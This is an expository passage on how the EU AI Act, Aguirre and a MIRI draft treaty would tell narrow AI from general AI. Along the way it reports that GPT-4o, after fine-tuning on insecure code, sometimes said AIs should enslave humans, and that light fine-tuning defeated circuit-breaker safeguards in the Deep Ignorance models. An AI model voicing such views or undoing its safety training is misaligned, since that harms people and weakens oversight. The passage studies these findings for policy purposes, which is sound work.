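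Training on a narrow task can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples included a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one job therefore has to test its behaviour outside that job too.

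### How EU law decides whether a model is general

Regulators need a way to tell whether a model is narrow without relying on the developer's description. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

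In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said it couldn't list the abilities and tasks that would make a model general. Instead, it gave an indicative test with two conditions. The developer must have used more than 10²³ computing operations to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video.

A direct judgement of breadth can override the test. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech. It meets the condition on computing power, and it meets the condition on outputs because it produces text, but it isn't a general-purpose model if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Models that play chess or predict the weather fail the condition on outputs, however much computing power their developers use.

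The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* show how uncertain the test can be. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which for these models is

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

This is less than a quarter of the threshold, so the Commission's test suggests that these models are outside the definition. But the Act's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by a method like the one used here, should count as general, which suggests that these models are covered. Since the Commission's test is only indicative, a regulator would have to examine what the models can do.

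Computing power is an even poorer measure of changes to a model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, roughly 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training, was enough to defeat circuit breaking. A customer could therefore restore an ability that the developer had suppressed and remain far below the threshold.

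### Proposals that would permit narrow AI

Some proposals would restrict general systems much more severely while still allowing narrow ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines the danger as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would apply the heaviest regulation and liability to systems with all three, and lighter rules to those that are weak, narrow or passive. He would also prohibit training a system with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

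A draft international agreement published by MIRI in 2025 relies more on limits to computing power. It would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Its enforcement agency could authorise exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The table applies these criteria to four cases. The computing power for the transcriber is invented.

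| System | EU guidelines | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations | Not general, if it does nothing else | Narrow and passive, so lighter rules | Prohibited without an exception |
| Filtered language model from *Deep Ignorance* | Unclear | Fairly general but weak, so lighter rules | Below the prohibited level |
| Protein designer with a pivotal engineering ability | Not general, if it produces only designs | Narrow, so lighter rules unless its uses are risky | Depends on computing power and exceptions |
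| Capable chatbot that a customer puts in a harness | The same general-purpose model as before | May move into the most restricted group | No change, if nobody trains it further |

Limits on computing power are the easiest to apply because inspectors can count chips and monitor data centres. But they don't separate narrow systems from general ones, so MIRI's draft has to do this through its exceptions. Exempting a whole field is risky because a field like medical technology could easily include protein design, the ability that Yudkowsky thinks might be pivotal in an otherwise narrow system. The agency would have to examine what each system could do as well as its developer's intended use.

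Aguirre's criteria are closer to the properties that make a system dangerous, but they are harder to measure. The developer could sell the chatbot as a passive system, and a customer could make it autonomous within hours by adding a harness. A regulator would therefore have to rate the most autonomous system that people could easily build from it. Many general models would then lose the benefit of being passive. The criteria work better for a system such as AlphaFold, which has no general abilities for a harness to use.

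Someone who claims a system is narrow could offer better evidence than its purpose or size. The developer could disclose what was in the training data. Independent testers could check for the abilities the system is supposed to lack, then check again after giving it relevant documents, tools and other agents to work with. They could also try to restore those abilities by fine-tuning. If a little fine-tuning was enough, the system was never safely narrow. Failure to restore them would be weaker evidence because, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, a different method might have worked.

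The tests must also be hard to pass without the knowledge they are meant to measure. On the biology questions used in *Deep Ignorance*, a program that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A tester who didn't notice this could conclude that a model had learned a good deal of biology when it hadn't. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The collection these questions came from cost more than $200,000 to make, and a regulator would need something comparable for every ability a narrow system is supposed to lack.
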